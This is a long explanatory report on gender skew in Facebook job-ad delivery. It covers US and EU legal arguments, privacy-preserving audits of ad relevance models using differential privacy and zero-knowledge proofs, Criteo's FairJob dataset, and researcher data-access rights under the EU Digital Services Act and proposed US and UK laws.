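Courts disagree about whether Section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act covers a platform's own choices about who sees what. In *Force v. Facebook* (2019), a federal appeals court in New York held that it does. Victims of Hamas attacks had argued that Facebook's algorithms recommended the group's content, and the court treated recommending as part of publishing. But in 2008 another federal appeals court had refused to protect the flat-sharing site Roommates.com, which required users to state their sex and sexual orientation and used the answers to decide who saw which listings.

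The closest case to job ads is *Liapes v. Facebook*. A woman complained that Facebook had kept insurance ads from her because of her age and sex, partly through its delivery algorithm. In 2023, a California appeals court ruled that Section 230 did not stop her case at the outset, because Facebook had helped to create the alleged discrimination. The ruling fits the truckers' theory well, because they complain about what Facebook did with ads that employers had opened to everyone. But it binds only California's lower courts, and a federal court elsewhere could follow *Force*.

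### Whether delivery follows users' interests

Besides the procedural arguments, Meta can argue anywhere that Facebook only reflects differences that already exist. On this view, advertisers want clicks, users prefer relevant ads, and if more men than women click on ads for mechanic jobs, more men will see them.

This argument has some merit. Women are about 8% of American truck drivers, so an audience that was 5% female is not far from the mix of people who hold the licence the job usually requires. The firefighter ad would be harder to defend in this way. The job was entry level, the employer wrote that it had received "very few applications so far", and Facebook still showed the ad to an audience that was 14% women.

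The defence also assumes that delivery mirrors interest, but an auction can greatly exaggerate differences in interest. In the invented example from the start, the job ad won two in three auctions for men, whose predicted click rate was 3%. Suppose women's predicted rate were 1.08%, with the same bid and rivals. The ad's total value for a woman would be 2.00 × 0.0108 + 0.01, or about 0.032, and it would win only one auction in 36. Men would be 96% of the audience, the same as for Global Witness's mechanic ads. They would be less than three times as likely as women to click, but 24 times as likely to see the ad. If showings were proportional to interest, women would be about 27% of the audience instead of 4%.

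Clicks are also a poor measure of interest once an algorithm selects who sees an ad, because women who don't see the ad cannot click on it. More clicks do not guarantee more showings either, as Lambrecht and Tucker's study of a science careers ad showed.

Even an accurate average may not be a lawful reason for showing a job ad to fewer women. The truckers' lawyers point out that a female mechanic looking for work as a mechanic still has a far smaller chance of seeing the ad than a man in the same position, because the algorithm treats women as a group. The US Supreme Court rejected a similar use of averages in 1978, in *City of Los Angeles v. Manhart*. The city had made female employees pay more into their pensions because women live longer on average. The court held that Title VII protects individuals, and some of these women would not live longer.

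In Europe the defence would have to pass the test for indirect discrimination. Showing people relevant ads is probably a legitimate aim, and predicting clicks is a plausible way to pursue it. Meta would find it hard to prove that it needs an audience that is 96% men, when it could limit the skew as it does for American housing ads, or let the employer pay to reach everyone equally.

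## Letting researchers query the platform's predictions privately

The Dutch and French complaints established that Facebook showed jobs unequally to men and women, but nobody outside Meta learned what click rates its model had predicted for either group. In *Having your Privacy Cake and Eating it Too*, Imana and colleagues propose platform-supported auditing, which would let a platform disclose such predictions without handing over its model or exposing its users. An approved researcher would submit a job ad and a list of people, and the platform would return a summary of how relevant its model rated the ad for them, with random noise added. Imana and colleagues assume that a law requires the platform to take part.

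### How a query works

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether Meta's relevance estimator favours men for the haulage firm's driving job.

1. The auditor recruits volunteers, who state their sex and whether they hold a lorry licence. The auditor then uploads the ad with two lists of accounts, one of qualified men and one of qualified women.
2. The platform scores every person on the lists with the relevance estimator it uses for real ads. It holds constant anything that depends on the moment, such as the time of day or how long someone has been logged in.
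3. The platform sorts the scores into bands and counts the men and the women in each band. It adds random noise to every count and returns only the noisy counts, which form a histogram.
4. The auditor compares the men's histogram with the women's.

The auditor never sees the platform's code, its training data or any one person's score. Volunteers supply their account names, so the platform can find all of them, whereas it can't find every voter on the lists used in a paired-ad audit.

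An auditor who queries the scores can study the platform's predictions separately from the effects of bids, rival ads and who is online, which is not possible with test ads. The auditor can also study any trait that volunteers are willing to state, including race or disability, without using location as a stand-in. Because the auditor buys no ads, testing fifty occupations costs little more than testing three.

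Unequal scores would not show whether the model uses the sex listed on a person's profile or infers it from their activity, which matters for distinguishing direct from indirect discrimination. To find out, the platform would have to score the same people again with that field changed. The proposal does not include such a query, but the same interface could support it.

### Why the counts need noise

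A relevance score can reveal private information. If a platform rates an ad for disability insurance as highly relevant to someone, that person may well be disabled or care for someone who is. A high score for a job ad might suggest that a person wants to leave their employer.

Even if the platform reports only how many people fall into each band of predictions, an auditor could still work out one person's band. The auditor could submit a list of 1,000 women, then the same list without one of them, and see which band's count fell by one.

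Differential privacy blocks this comparison. A procedure M that turns a list into published results is ε-differentially private if, for any two lists D₁ and D₂ that differ by one person and any set S of possible results,

Pr[M(D₁) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D₂) ∈ S]

The privacy parameter ε (epsilon) sets how much one person's presence on the list can affect the results. With ε = 1, no result is more than 2.7 times as likely with the woman on the list as without her. With ε = 0.1, the limit is 1.1 times.

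A platform can meet this standard by adding noise from a Laplace distribution with a scale of 1/ε to each count. The distribution peaks at zero, and the average size of the noise equals the scale, so ε = 1 changes each count by one person on average. This much noise is enough because adding or removing one person changes only one count, by one.

The privacy guarantee is a little weaker here than it appears. The auditor wrote the list and knows who is on it, so the secret is which band each person falls into. Moving someone from one band to another changes two counts, which doubles the effective ε. At ε = 1, this raises the limit from 2.7 to 7.4.

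Imana and colleagues had already asked platforms in 2021 to replace improvised privacy measures with methods like this one. An auditor can calculate how Laplace noise affects a result, but it is much harder to calculate the effect of data a platform withholds, as LinkedIn did for counties with few viewers.

### Which difference counts as unfair

For job ads, the proposal uses a standard called equality of opportunity. The relevance estimator meets it if qualified men and women are equally likely to receive any given score. Because the standard compares only qualified people, a platform cannot attribute a difference in scores to differences in qualifications. The 2021 audit ruled out the same defence by pairing similar jobs.

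Since no real system would match exactly, the auditor measures a fairness gap:

Fairness gap = the largest difference, in any band, between the share of qualified men and the share of qualified women whose scores fall there

The estimator passes if the gap is no larger than a tolerance α (alpha) that the auditor chooses.

Comparing groups one score band at a time can miss large differences between them. Suppose there are 100 bands, with the women spread evenly over the lower 50 and the men over the upper 50. Every man outscores every woman, yet each band holds only 2% of one group, so the fairness gap is 2 percentage points. The paper also gives a version for continuous scores, which compares the share of each group above every score. Auditors of job ads would do better to use that version, which gives a gap of 100 points in this example.

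The choice of α also needs care. Imana and colleagues use 0.2 as an example and liken it to the four-fifths rule, an American hiring guideline under which each group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the highest group's rate. But the rule uses the ratio of the rates, while the fairness gap is the difference between them. If 10% of qualified men and 5% of qualified women scored high enough to see the job, the women's rate would be half the men's, far below four fifths, but the fairness gap would be 0.05, well within the tolerance.

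### An example with 1,000 people in each group

In this invented example, the auditor lists 1,000 qualified men and 1,000 qualified women, and sets ε at 1. The top band covers predicted click rates above 2.5%, the rate the driving ad needed to win its auction in the example at the start. It contains 300 of the men and 250 of the women, a gap of 5 percentage points.

The platform draws noise of +1.2 for the men and −0.7 for the women, and returns counts of 301.2 and 249.3. The auditor measures a gap of 5.2 points instead of 5. The noise added to a given count would exceed three people only about once in twenty queries.

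Because of chance in who volunteers, another 1,000 men and 1,000 women would typically produce a gap about 2 points higher or lower, ten times the typical effect of the noise.

If the auditor wants to test ten jobs on the same people, the privacy losses add up. Ten queries at ε = 1 would give a total of 10, which guarantees only that a result is at most about 22,000 times as likely with a person's data as without it. That is too weak to be useful, so the ten queries have to share a privacy budget. If the total stays at 1, each query gets 0.1.

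| | One query | Each of ten queries |
|---|---|---|
| ε for the query | 1 | 0.1 |
| Typical noise in each count | 1.4 people | 14 people |
| Typical effect of noise on the gap | 0.2 points | 2 points |
| Typical effect of who volunteered | 2 points | 2 points |
| Z-score for a 5-point gap | 2.5 | 1.8 |

(The typical figures are standard deviations.) With ten queries, the same gap falls below the usual threshold of 1.96, and the auditor can no longer rule out chance. Increasing each group to about 1,620 people would bring the Z-score back to 2.5, because the noise stays the same size however long the list is. The auditor could also use different volunteers for different jobs, since the privacy budget is counted separately for each person.

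Imana and colleagues leave open how to divide the budget and how often to renew it. A platform that set a very small budget could make auditing nearly useless while appearing to protect its users.

### How many people an audit needs

The main mathematical result in the proposal is a sample size that guarantees a given accuracy despite the noise. With |A| groups, |Y| bands and an accepted probability of error δ (delta), the number of qualified people needed in each group is

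Without noise: n ≥ (2/α²) × ln(2|A||Y|/δ)

With noise: n ≥ (8/α²) × ln(3|A||Y|/δ)

With two groups, 100 bands, a tolerance of 0.2 and a 5% chance of error, an audit needs 450 people without noise and 1,879 with it, about 4.2 times as many. The researchers prove that this factor never exceeds 6.34. It reaches 6.34 only with a single group, a single band and a 100% chance of error, so the realistic figure is close to 4.

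Even the factor of 4 overstates how many more volunteers privacy requires. It arises because the proof splits the permitted error equally between the choice of volunteers and the noise, and halving the error allowed for the choice of volunteers quadruples the number needed. At ε = 1, the noise needs far less than half of the permitted error. Allotting it 15% and otherwise following the same proof reduces the requirement to about 650 people, or 1.4 times the number needed without noise.

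The theorem holds only if ε is greater than α/2, which is 0.1 here. Each of the ten queries in the example would have an ε of exactly 0.1, so the theorem would not apply to them. The theorem also assumes that the auditor draws people independently and at random within each group.

Its guarantee is also looser than the definition of α suggests. The calculation keeps the measured share of each group in each band within 10 percentage points of the truth, so the measured gap between two groups can be off by 20 points. An estimator that just passed with a measured gap of 20 points could have a true gap of 40. The proof requires a smaller permitted error whenever the measured gap is above zero, but the final formula omits this. Reducing α to 0.05 would require about 30,000 qualified people in each group.

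An auditor with a narrower question needs a much smaller sample. The theorem covers all 100 bands at once, but the worked example tests only one band, chosen in advance, so 1,000 people per group are enough to estimate the gap to within about 4 points.

### Whether the platform runs its real model

A platform that knows an auditor is querying it could switch to a fairer model during the audit. Imana and colleagues admit it is a strong assumption that platforms won't do this. But they argue that cheating under a legal duty would be costly, as Volkswagen found after it broke emissions rules. They add that errors embarrass platforms, as when Facebook gave researchers faulty data that undermined their work. They also compare platform audits to financial audits, which are useful even though some companies commit fraud.

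A platform could cheat an audit, as Volkswagen did when its cars detected emissions tests and ran cleaner during them. Outsiders uncovered this by measuring the cars' emissions on the road. Auditors could similarly check a platform's scores by running paired test ads. If the scores for men and women were equal but real ads for similar jobs kept reaching different audiences, the auditor would have reason to question whether the scores were real.

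Later designs replace some of the trust with cryptography. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) describes a scheme called ZkAudit. The platform first publishes a commitment, a short code computed from its model and training data, so that it cannot later pass off a different model as the committed one. The auditor then sends a calculation, which in this case could be the histogram of scores. The platform returns the result with a zero-knowledge proof, which lets anyone verify that the platform did the calculation correctly on the committed model, without seeing the model's weights.

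The researchers tested this on image classifiers and on a small recommender system that was based on a Facebook design and trained on film ratings. Auditing the recommender cost as little as $10, and checking a proof takes about 10 milliseconds. An ad platform's model would be far larger, and proofs about it would cost more. The scheme also reveals the model's architecture.

*Confidential Guardian* (2025) applies similar proofs to something closer to the histogram. The provider sorts its predictions on the auditor's data into bands and proves that the predicted probabilities in each band roughly match how often the predicted outcome occurred. For job ads, such a proof could show whether the estimator underrates women's interest. It would not show that men and women got equal scores, because accurate predictions can differ between groups.

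A proof is of little use if the platform knew the audit data in advance. Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) showed in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* that a provider with this knowledge can train a model that scores over 99% in the audit but under 30% on fresh data of the same kind. In a job-ad audit, the platform should therefore commit to its model before it receives the list of volunteers.

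Two gaps would remain. The platform also supplies the volunteers' browsing histories and other inputs, and a proof that it ran the model correctly does not show that those inputs are genuine. The platform might also pick everyone else's ads with a different model from the one it committed to. Ruling that out would take a proof for every ad shown, which would probably be too slow for an ad auction.

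Secure hardware is an alternative that needs less computation. The platform would run the audit inside a protected part of a processor that certifies which model it ran. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) favours this approach for language models with tens of billions of parameters, because zero-knowledge proofs still require too much computation at that size.

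### Who counts as qualified and who volunteers

Equality of opportunity depends on somebody deciding who is qualified. This is easy for pizza delivery, since nearly anyone who can drive is qualified. For lorry driving, the auditor could require either a licence or two years' experience, and requiring experience would exclude most women who might take up the trade.

Vladimirova, Diemert and Pavone (2024), who published a dataset of job ads from the advertising company Criteo in *FairJob*, reject the metric on these grounds. They think it preserves existing bias when the benefit is an opportunity. They use demographic parity instead, which compares all men with all women regardless of qualifications.

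Their objection is stronger for entry-level jobs than for skilled ones. An employer that needs a licensed driver next week gains nothing from reaching people without a licence, and a platform could fairly say so. Auditors can ask volunteers about their qualifications and report both comparisons, so they do not have to choose one in advance.

Recruiting enough people is harder. Few women drive lorries, so an auditor would have to screen a great many volunteers to find 1,879 women with the licence. Equality of opportunity becomes unworkable if almost nobody in one group qualifies. With one qualified woman and a million qualified men, for example, the platform would have to treat all the men as it treats her.

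The volunteers may also differ from other users. For example, the result would be distorted if the women who joined were unusually active online and the men were not, because activity affects the predictions. Imana and colleagues suggest that platforms could instead draw a random sample of users who have stated their sex or race. This sample would be more representative, but the company under investigation would control who is in it.

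### From scores to audiences

Even if the scores were equal, men and women might not see a job ad equally often, because shops may still outbid the employer to reach women. Querying the scores would also miss the effect of Meta's Variance Reduction System, which adjusts bids without changing the predictions, so an auditor would find the same gap in scores whether the system was on or off.

The opposite error is also possible. Auctions can turn a small gap in scores into a large gap in audiences, so a tolerance that sounds strict for scores may allow large differences in who sees the ad. The auditor can limit this problem by placing band boundaries at the score typically needed to win an auction, but only if the platform discloses that score.

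The timing of a query also matters, because a trial ad has no history of clicks. Researchers who query the predictions on the first day could find equal scores for men and women, even for an ad that shifts towards men over the following week.

These limits are a reason to combine scores with delivery figures, which Meta's EU ad library already publishes. If a job ad in Italy reached an audience of 75% men but qualified men and women had equal scores, the imbalance would probably come from the employer's targeting or rival bids. If the scores were unequal, the platform would have to justify its model.

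### What platforms have tried

No platform or regulator appears to have run such an audit. In a December 2022 conference poster, Imana and colleagues said their next step was to work with an ad platform, but no such collaboration seems to have followed. The reviewer of Meta's housing settlement received totals of impressions, not predictions.

The closest trial came from the Christchurch Call, an alliance of governments and companies formed after a terrorist livestreamed his 2019 attack on two New Zealand mosques. Its pilot, which ended in November 2023, let four outside researchers query data from LinkedIn and the French video site Dailymotion. According to the British government's profile of the project, *OpenMined*, the researchers wrote their code on mock data with the same structure as the real records. They then sent it to the company's server, and the company could review the code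 before running it. The software enforced a privacy budget the company had set.

LinkedIn's data had about 70 million rows, each recording the top-ranked post in a member's feed during one session, according to OpenDP, which develops the privacy software used in the pilot. One analysis looked at how LinkedIn's algorithm distributes job postings across industries. OpenMined's *New Research Shows Promise for Safe, Secure & Private Auditing* also reports that LinkedIn spread content more evenly than Dailymotion, where the top 10% of videos received 75% of recommendations.

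The pilot shows that a large platform can let outside researchers query its data under differential privacy. But it covered public posts, not paid job ads, and the researchers analysed what members had already been shown. They could not submit an ad and see how the model would score a woman who had never seen it.

Partnership on AI's *Eyes Off My Data* describes how Apple used a related technique, differentially private statistics, to assess a new feature for bias. This is evidence that the method works on sensitive demographic data, though Apple was checking its own product.

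### Publishing job-ad records instead

A platform could avoid live queries by releasing a dataset once. In *P2NIA* (2025), the auditor names a protected group and a number of records, and the platform releases a synthetic or anonymised dataset of that size with differential privacy built in. The auditor can then run any number of calculations without using up a privacy budget.

Private queries add noise to the platform's real scores, which makes the results less accurate. But the size of the noise is known, so auditors can allow for it more easily than for the distortion in synthetic data. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Meaningful Data Access for Quantitative Algorithm Audits* found that synthetic data tended to hide disparities, so auditors underestimated bias.

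FairJob is the best example of real job-ad data that an advertising company has released. It comes from Criteo, which places ads on other companies' websites, and has 1,072,226 rows from a five-month job campaign. Each row describes one job ad shown to one user, with anonymised features of the user and the ad, whether the position is senior, and whether the user clicked. Users clicked on 0.7% of the ads.

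Criteo does not know its users' sex, so the dataset uses a proxy. The company could label about 40% of products as male or female, and it assigned each user the sex that was more common among the products they had looked at. A woman who shops for her husband may be counted as a man. Vladimirova and colleagues say they cannot check how often the proxy is right.

In the released rows, 64% of the ads shown to "female" users were for senior jobs, compared with 69% for "male" users. These figures do not reliably measure Criteo's actual delivery, because the company sampled the rows unevenly to protect business information and warns against treating the totals as facts about the world. The data also include only ads that people saw and nothing about those people's qualifications, so researchers cannot use them to test for equality of opportunity.

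The paper's most revealing figures are in a separate table and cover an earlier stage, when Criteo picks which campaign to enter in the auction for a given user.

| Sex by proxy | Share of all users Criteo advertises to | Share of users picked for the job campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Female | 53.6% | 39.2% |
| Male | 46.4% | 60.7% |

"Male" users were almost 1.8 times as likely to be picked as "female" ones. The released rows contain equal numbers of each, so someone with only the dataset could not detect this gap.

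FairJob is more useful for testing remedies. Vladimirova and colleagues trained a click-prediction model twice, with and without the sex proxy. Removing the proxy shrank the average difference between the predictions for men and women on senior jobs by only 14%, because other features carried much of the same information. This was a single run, but it suggests that a platform could not make its predictions neutral just by deleting the sex field. Adding a penalty for unequal predictions during training reduced the difference further but made the predictions somewhat less accurate.

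The proxy limits what the campaign figures can show about women and men. Errors in guessing race tend to shrink measured skew, but the same can't be assumed for Criteo, because both the proxy and the ad selection depend on browsing. A system that picks users who look at power tools would seem to favour men even if many of those users were women, so the gap by actual sex could be smaller than the table suggests.

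## Legal rights to platform data for researchers

Private queries of the relevance estimator would work only if a law made platforms answer them. The closest existing law is Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA). It entitles researchers to data from the very large platforms that must keep ad libraries under Article 39, including Facebook, Instagram, LinkedIn and TikTok. Researchers can ask for public data or, after a regulator has vetted them, for non-public data. As of September 2026, nobody had obtained any of the non-public data.

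### Public data

Researchers apply directly to the platform for public data. According to the article's text in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, they must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect the data and request only the data they need. They do not have to work at a university, so a campaign group such as Global Witness could apply.

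The Commission's decision against X settled several disputes about this right. Digital Watch's *EU decision regulates researcher access to data under the DSA* explains that platforms may not set prices that restrict research, reject people for their affiliation or location, or ban scraping (automated copying of web pages) by contract. Tech Policy Press' *What the X fine reveals about data access under Article 40* adds that the only geographical condition is that the research must concern risks in the EU. Approval rates still differ widely, with X rejecting about three quarters of applications and TikTok approving about three quarters.

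For job ads, public data is mostly what the ad library already shows. A legal right to this data could help a researcher collect thousands of entries at once, but it would not provide data on the eligible audience or the platform's predictions.

### Why job-ad discrimination counts as a systemic risk

Researchers can use either route only to study "systemic risks" in the EU. The act describes these as risks "stemming from the design or functioning" of a platform's service and its related systems (quoted in Peers, *Digital Services Act*, 2026). Article 34 of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022) includes negative effects on fundamental rights, such as the right to non-discrimination. It also requires platforms to consider how their systems for selecting and presenting ads influence the risks.

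A study of ad delivery is much easier to defend as research on systemic risk than a study of targeting alone, because the same algorithm handles every job ad on the platform. Against a study of targeting alone, a platform could object with some force that one employer's decision to exclude women is the employer's fault and hardly systemic. The Dutch and French decisions on Facebook's job ads give an applicant good evidence that the risk is real, and the Commission rejected X's narrow reading of "systemic risk".

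Article 40 also covers research on whether a platform's remedies work. A researcher could therefore ask Meta whether it runs VRS, or anything similar, on job ads in Europe, and request the results.

### From application to access

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025), usually called the delegated act, sets out the procedure for requesting non-public data and took effect in October 2025. Researchers apply through an online portal to a Digital Services Coordinator, the national regulator for the DSA. They can go through the coordinator in their own country, which gives an initial opinion, but the coordinator in the country where the platform has its EU base decides. For Meta, LinkedIn and TikTok, that is Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán.

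Applicants must belong to a research organisation, usually a university or a non-profit institute. The act's recitals allow for civil society organisations that do scientific research to support their public-interest mission, so a campaign group might qualify, but partnering with a university would be safer. Applicants must also meet the conditions for public data, show that the project studies a systemic risk or a remedy, and promise to publish the results free of charge. Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access* tells them to consider first whether public data would be enough.

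If the coordinator approves, the applicants become vetted researchers for that one project. The coordinator then sends the platform a reasoned request that specifies the data, the deadline and the safeguards. The data may go directly to the researchers or stay in a secure processing environment, where they can analyse it but not remove it. A third party can run that environment. The platform must provide codebooks and records of changes to explain the data, and may not forbid standard analytical software.

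The platform can ask the coordinator to change the request on two grounds, that it does not have the data or that access would seriously endanger its security or its confidential information, especially trade secrets. Either way, it must propose an alternative. If the coordinator rejects the change, the platform can ask for mediation at its own expense, though the coordinator can decline to take part.

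| Step | Who acts | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Decision on the application | Coordinator | 80 working days, extendable with reasons |
| Request for changes | Platform | 15 days |
| Decision on the changes | Coordinator | 15 days |
| Request for mediation | Platform | 5 working days |
| Choice of mediator and start | Coordinator and platform | 20 working days |
| Mediation | Coordinator and platform | 40 working days |

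If every step took the full time, the process would last almost eight months, and the platform could also go to court. Irish law obliges the platform to give access once a reasoned request exists, according to the Law Reform Commission's updated text of the *Broadcasting Act 2009* (2009), but the same act lets the platform appeal, according to a law firm's note on Mondaq.

### A model request

Suppose a team at an Italian university wants to know why the haulage firm's driving ad reached an audience that was 75% male, and whether other job ads are skewed in the same way. It could ask Meta for data on 1,000 job ads, 50 for each of 20 occupations, that ran in Italy over six months and reached at least 1,000 accounts each. The team should choose the ads from Meta's library and list their ID numbers in the request, so that Meta cannot choose which ads to disclose.

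The request needs to justify its sample size, because the coordinator will check that the request is necessary and proportionate. If men's share of the audience typically varies by 12 percentage points between ads for the same job, the average of 50 ads is accurate to within about three points. Doubling the sample to 100 ads would only reduce that margin to a little over two points.

| Data for each ad | Support in the delegated act | Likely objection |
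|---|---|---|
| Impressions, reach and clicks, by age and sex | Lists users' exposure to content and engagement with it | Small groups could identify people |
| Spending and cost per click | Lists cost per click and other ad prices | Employers' budgets are confidential |
| Eligible audience, by age and sex | Lists data on ad targeting, without naming this figure | Meta does not calculate it in Europe |
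| Estimated action rates, by age and sex | Lists data on profiling, without naming predictions | Trade secret, or not stored |
| Results of any tests of VRS in Europe | Lists A/B tests, which compare versions of a feature | No such tests exist |

The delivery counts are the part of the request least likely to be refused. Meta already publishes reach by age and sex, and the team could ask it to merge any group of fewer than ten people. Meta worked out the eligible audience for American housing ads under its settlement with the Justice Department, so it would also struggle to claim that it cannot do so here.

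Meta would probably resist requests for its estimated action rates most strongly. Annabell (2026), in *Regulating a floating signifier*, notes that neither the DSA nor the delegated act defines "data", and argues that platforms exploit this by narrowing the term to aggregated, predefined datasets. The team should therefore ask for predictions that Meta recorded in real auctions. Meta could much more easily refuse to score an invented ad for a list of volunteers, as in a private query, because a platform can refuse a request for data that does not exist.

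Under the delegated act, a claim of trade secrecy should not automatically block access, but commercial considerations can justify stricter safeguards. The coordinator has to consider how likely and severe the harm would be, and whether the safeguards would prevent it. The EU's courts have not yet ruled on such a claim under Article 40. In a dispute over ad repositories, the General Court suspended Amazon's duty to publish information about its advertisers at the company's request, but the Court of Justice overturned the suspension, as Peers records.

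If the coordinator accepted part of Meta's argument, Meta could replace each rate with a rank, such as "in the top 5% of the eligible audience for this ad". This would hide the predicted rates while still showing whether men ranked higher than women. But the team could no longer work out how much the predictions affected delivery, because the auction uses the rates themselves.

With the full data, the team could measure how much each cause contributed to the skew. Suppose, using invented figures, that men make up half of Meta's users in Italy and 60% of the eligible audience for the driving ad. The employer's targeting then accounts for 10 of the 25 percentage points between an even split and the actual 75%. To divide up the other 15, the team would rerun the recorded auctions after giving each woman the predicted click rate of the man at the same rank. If the rerun audience were 66% male,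 predictions would account for 9 points, and rival bids and differences in time online for the other 6.

To do this, the team would also need the score that the ad had to beat in each auction, including the auctions it lost. The delegated act's phrase "other measures of advertising prices" arguably covers that score. The split is an estimate because the rerun assumes that rivals would have bid the same amounts, but no other method in use can separate these three causes for a real employer's ad.

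### Studying ethnic origin

Platforms in Europe may be unable to supply data on users' race or ethnic origin because they have no record of it. They also have a legal reason not to infer it. The DSA forbids platforms from showing ads based on profiling that uses sensitive data, a category that includes ethnic origin, religion and health but not sex or age. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, confirmed in September 2026 that this ban applies even if the platform has a valid legal basis for using the data (*Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR*, 2026). Meta's American method of balancing ad delivery by estimated race might therefore be unlawful in the EU, though the ban would not apply to balancing by sex.

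Researchers are in a better position than platforms to use sensitive data, because the delegated act allows them to process it for an approved project if they have a suitable legal basis, such as scientific research. A research team could recruit volunteers who state their ethnic origin and agree to share their ad records. A third party could run the secure environment, with Meta supplying the ad records and the team supplying the ethnic data, so that Meta never learns what the volunteers said about themselves. Meta's records could also include job ads that a volunteer was eligible to see but did not, which a browser extension would miss.

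The team could instead compare neighbourhoods. Suppose a job ad reaches 9.6 of every 1,000 users in areas where 10% of people belong to a minority, and 7.6 where 60% do. If each group sees the ad at the same rate everywhere, the two areas give

0.9 × M + 0.1 × m = 9.6 and 0.4 × M + 0.6 × m = 7.6

where M is the rate for the majority and m the rate for the minority. The solution is 10 per 1,000 for the majority and 6 for the minority. This method needs no one's ethnic origin, only local statistics, but those are missing where the census does not record ethnicity. The assumption behind it is also shaky, because people in poorer areas may see fewer of some job ads whatever their origin. A small panel of volunteers could test it.

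### What researchers have obtained so far

By 19 May 2026, the coordinators had received 49 applications for non-public data, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). Advertising transparency was among the main topics. Brandstätter (2026), in *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review*, quotes a Commission official as saying that no researcher yet had access. It is not possible to tell whether any applications concerned job ads, because the portal publishes a summary only after a coordinator issues a reasoned request.

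On 16 September, Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS told a conference that no application had yet succeeded (Bruns (2026), in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act*). By then, the 80-working-day deadline had passed for all 49 applications. Unless the applicants had withdrawn, the coordinators must have refused the applications, extended the deadline or sent them back for more work. No coordinator appears to have announced an approval since.

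The vetting is demanding, as the best-documented refusal shows. Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026), in *If at first you don't succeed*, describe their request for TikTok data on paid political content around Romania's 2024 presidential election. They applied through the Dutch coordinator on the day the portal opened, and the Irish regulator refused them in February 2026 because they had failed five of the seven conditions. For example, they had not justified the amount of data or the period, or shown that they could keep the data secure. Although both were full-time university researchers, they had not proved their affiliation, because their documents were not in a language the regulator accepts.

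Goanta and Iamnitchi conclude that an application is a legal procedure and needs a university's lawyers, data protection officer and security staff from the start. They also accept that they applied too early, before regulators had published guidance. A team studying job ads could avoid many of these problems by asking for totals instead of individual records, as in the model request above. It would still have to guess what data the platforms hold, a difficulty that Weller raised. The delegated act requires each platform to publish a catalogue of its data, but she called the catalogues highly superficial. Researchers may also ask for data that a catalogue omits.

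The Commission has enforced the right to public data more actively. It fined X partly for obstructing researchers, and AliExpress made commitments to avoid a fine. In October 2025 the Commission also issued preliminary findings that Meta and TikTok had made it too burdensome for researchers to get public data. Meta's later commitments do not seem to resolve this. *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content* (30 November 2026) covers how users report posts and challenge moderation decisions, and does not mention researchers. There is no sign of a final decision against either company on data access.

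If a platform ignores a researcher, the researcher may have to wait for regulators to act. According to Peers's survey, updated in October 2026, the case law has not yet clarified whether private parties can sue a very large platform for breaching the DSA.

### Risk assessments and independent audits

Very large platforms must also assess their systemic risks under Article 34, at least once a year and before introducing a feature likely to have a critical effect on those risks. Article 35 requires them to reduce the risks they find and lists changes to their advertising systems as one way to do so. They must also hire an independent auditor once a year to check their compliance. They must publish the risk assessment and the audit report, but may first remove confidential information.

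For job ads, a useful assessment would state how much men's share of the audience differs from their share of those eligible, by occupation and country, and what the platform did about it. Meta could calculate this for every job ad in Europe. But if it published the results, they could be enough to shift the burden of proof to Meta in a discrimination case. Platforms therefore have a reason to describe the risk of discrimination in general terms.

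The delegated act requires platforms' catalogues for researchers to include data on the risks the platforms have identified, so a platform that does not treat job-ad discrimination as a risk in its report can also leave it out of its catalogue. If the platform does identify this risk, the EDPB considers a data protection impact assessment, a formal study of the risks to the people whose data the system uses, likely to be mandatory.

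Auditors are a limited safeguard because the platform selects and pays them. X's auditors found its ad repository compliant, but the Commission later fined X over that repository. Auditors can also confirm that a platform assessed its risks without themselves measuring how any job ads were delivered.

The Commission can test the assessments itself, and did so more often in 2026. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement* (2026) describes this work as focusing on children's safety and addictive design, which leaves job ads a low priority. Regulators still have stronger powers than any researcher, because Article 40 lets the Commission and the Irish regulator demand data and an explanation of how an algorithm works and how the platform tested it. They need no vetting, and the 15-day procedure for requesting changes does not apply. Equality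 bodies do not have this power, although they, rather than these regulators, have ruled on job ads.

### The United States

The United States has no equivalent law. Senators Chris Coons and Bill Cassidy introduced the latest version of the U.S. Senate's *Platform Accountability and Transparency Act* (2025) on 1 December 2025, and the Senate referred it to its commerce committee. PolicySoup's summary of the bill, *Platform Accountability and Transparency Act*, lists it as still in committee.

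The bill would have the National Science Foundation, the federal agency that funds research, approve projects with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) involved. Researchers at American universities and non-profit organisations could apply, according to PolicyRisk's *Platform Accountability and Transparency Act*. Their projects would have to be non-commercial and in the public interest, and could not use private messages, biometric data or precise locations. Platforms would also have to disclose information about their ads and algorithms to the public. An earlier version of the bill covered platforms with at least 50 million monthly American users, according to MediaPost's *Senators Reintroduce Bill Requiring Platforms To Share Data With Researchers*.

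For research on job ads, the bill would have some advantages over Article 40. A non-profit group could apply without having to show that it is a research organisation, and researchers could ask for data on ad delivery by estimated race, because Meta has already estimated the race of American users for VRS. The Weizenbaum Institute's *Data Access for Researchers under the Data Services Act* confirms that researchers need not be based in the EU, so American auditors could apply under the DSA until a similar bill passes. They would have to study risks in Europe, but their findings on how the estimator treats men and women might well apply in the United States too.

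### The United Kingdom

The UK government has the power to create a right of access but has not used it. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 allows it to set up a framework for research into online safety (Boutopoulou, 2026, *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*). A taskforce report on how to build this framework, with Boutopoulou as lead author, recommends a statutory intermediary, an independent body that would give researchers data the platforms do not publish. The report says this is likely to take years and proposes clearer rules for scraping and data donation in the meantime.

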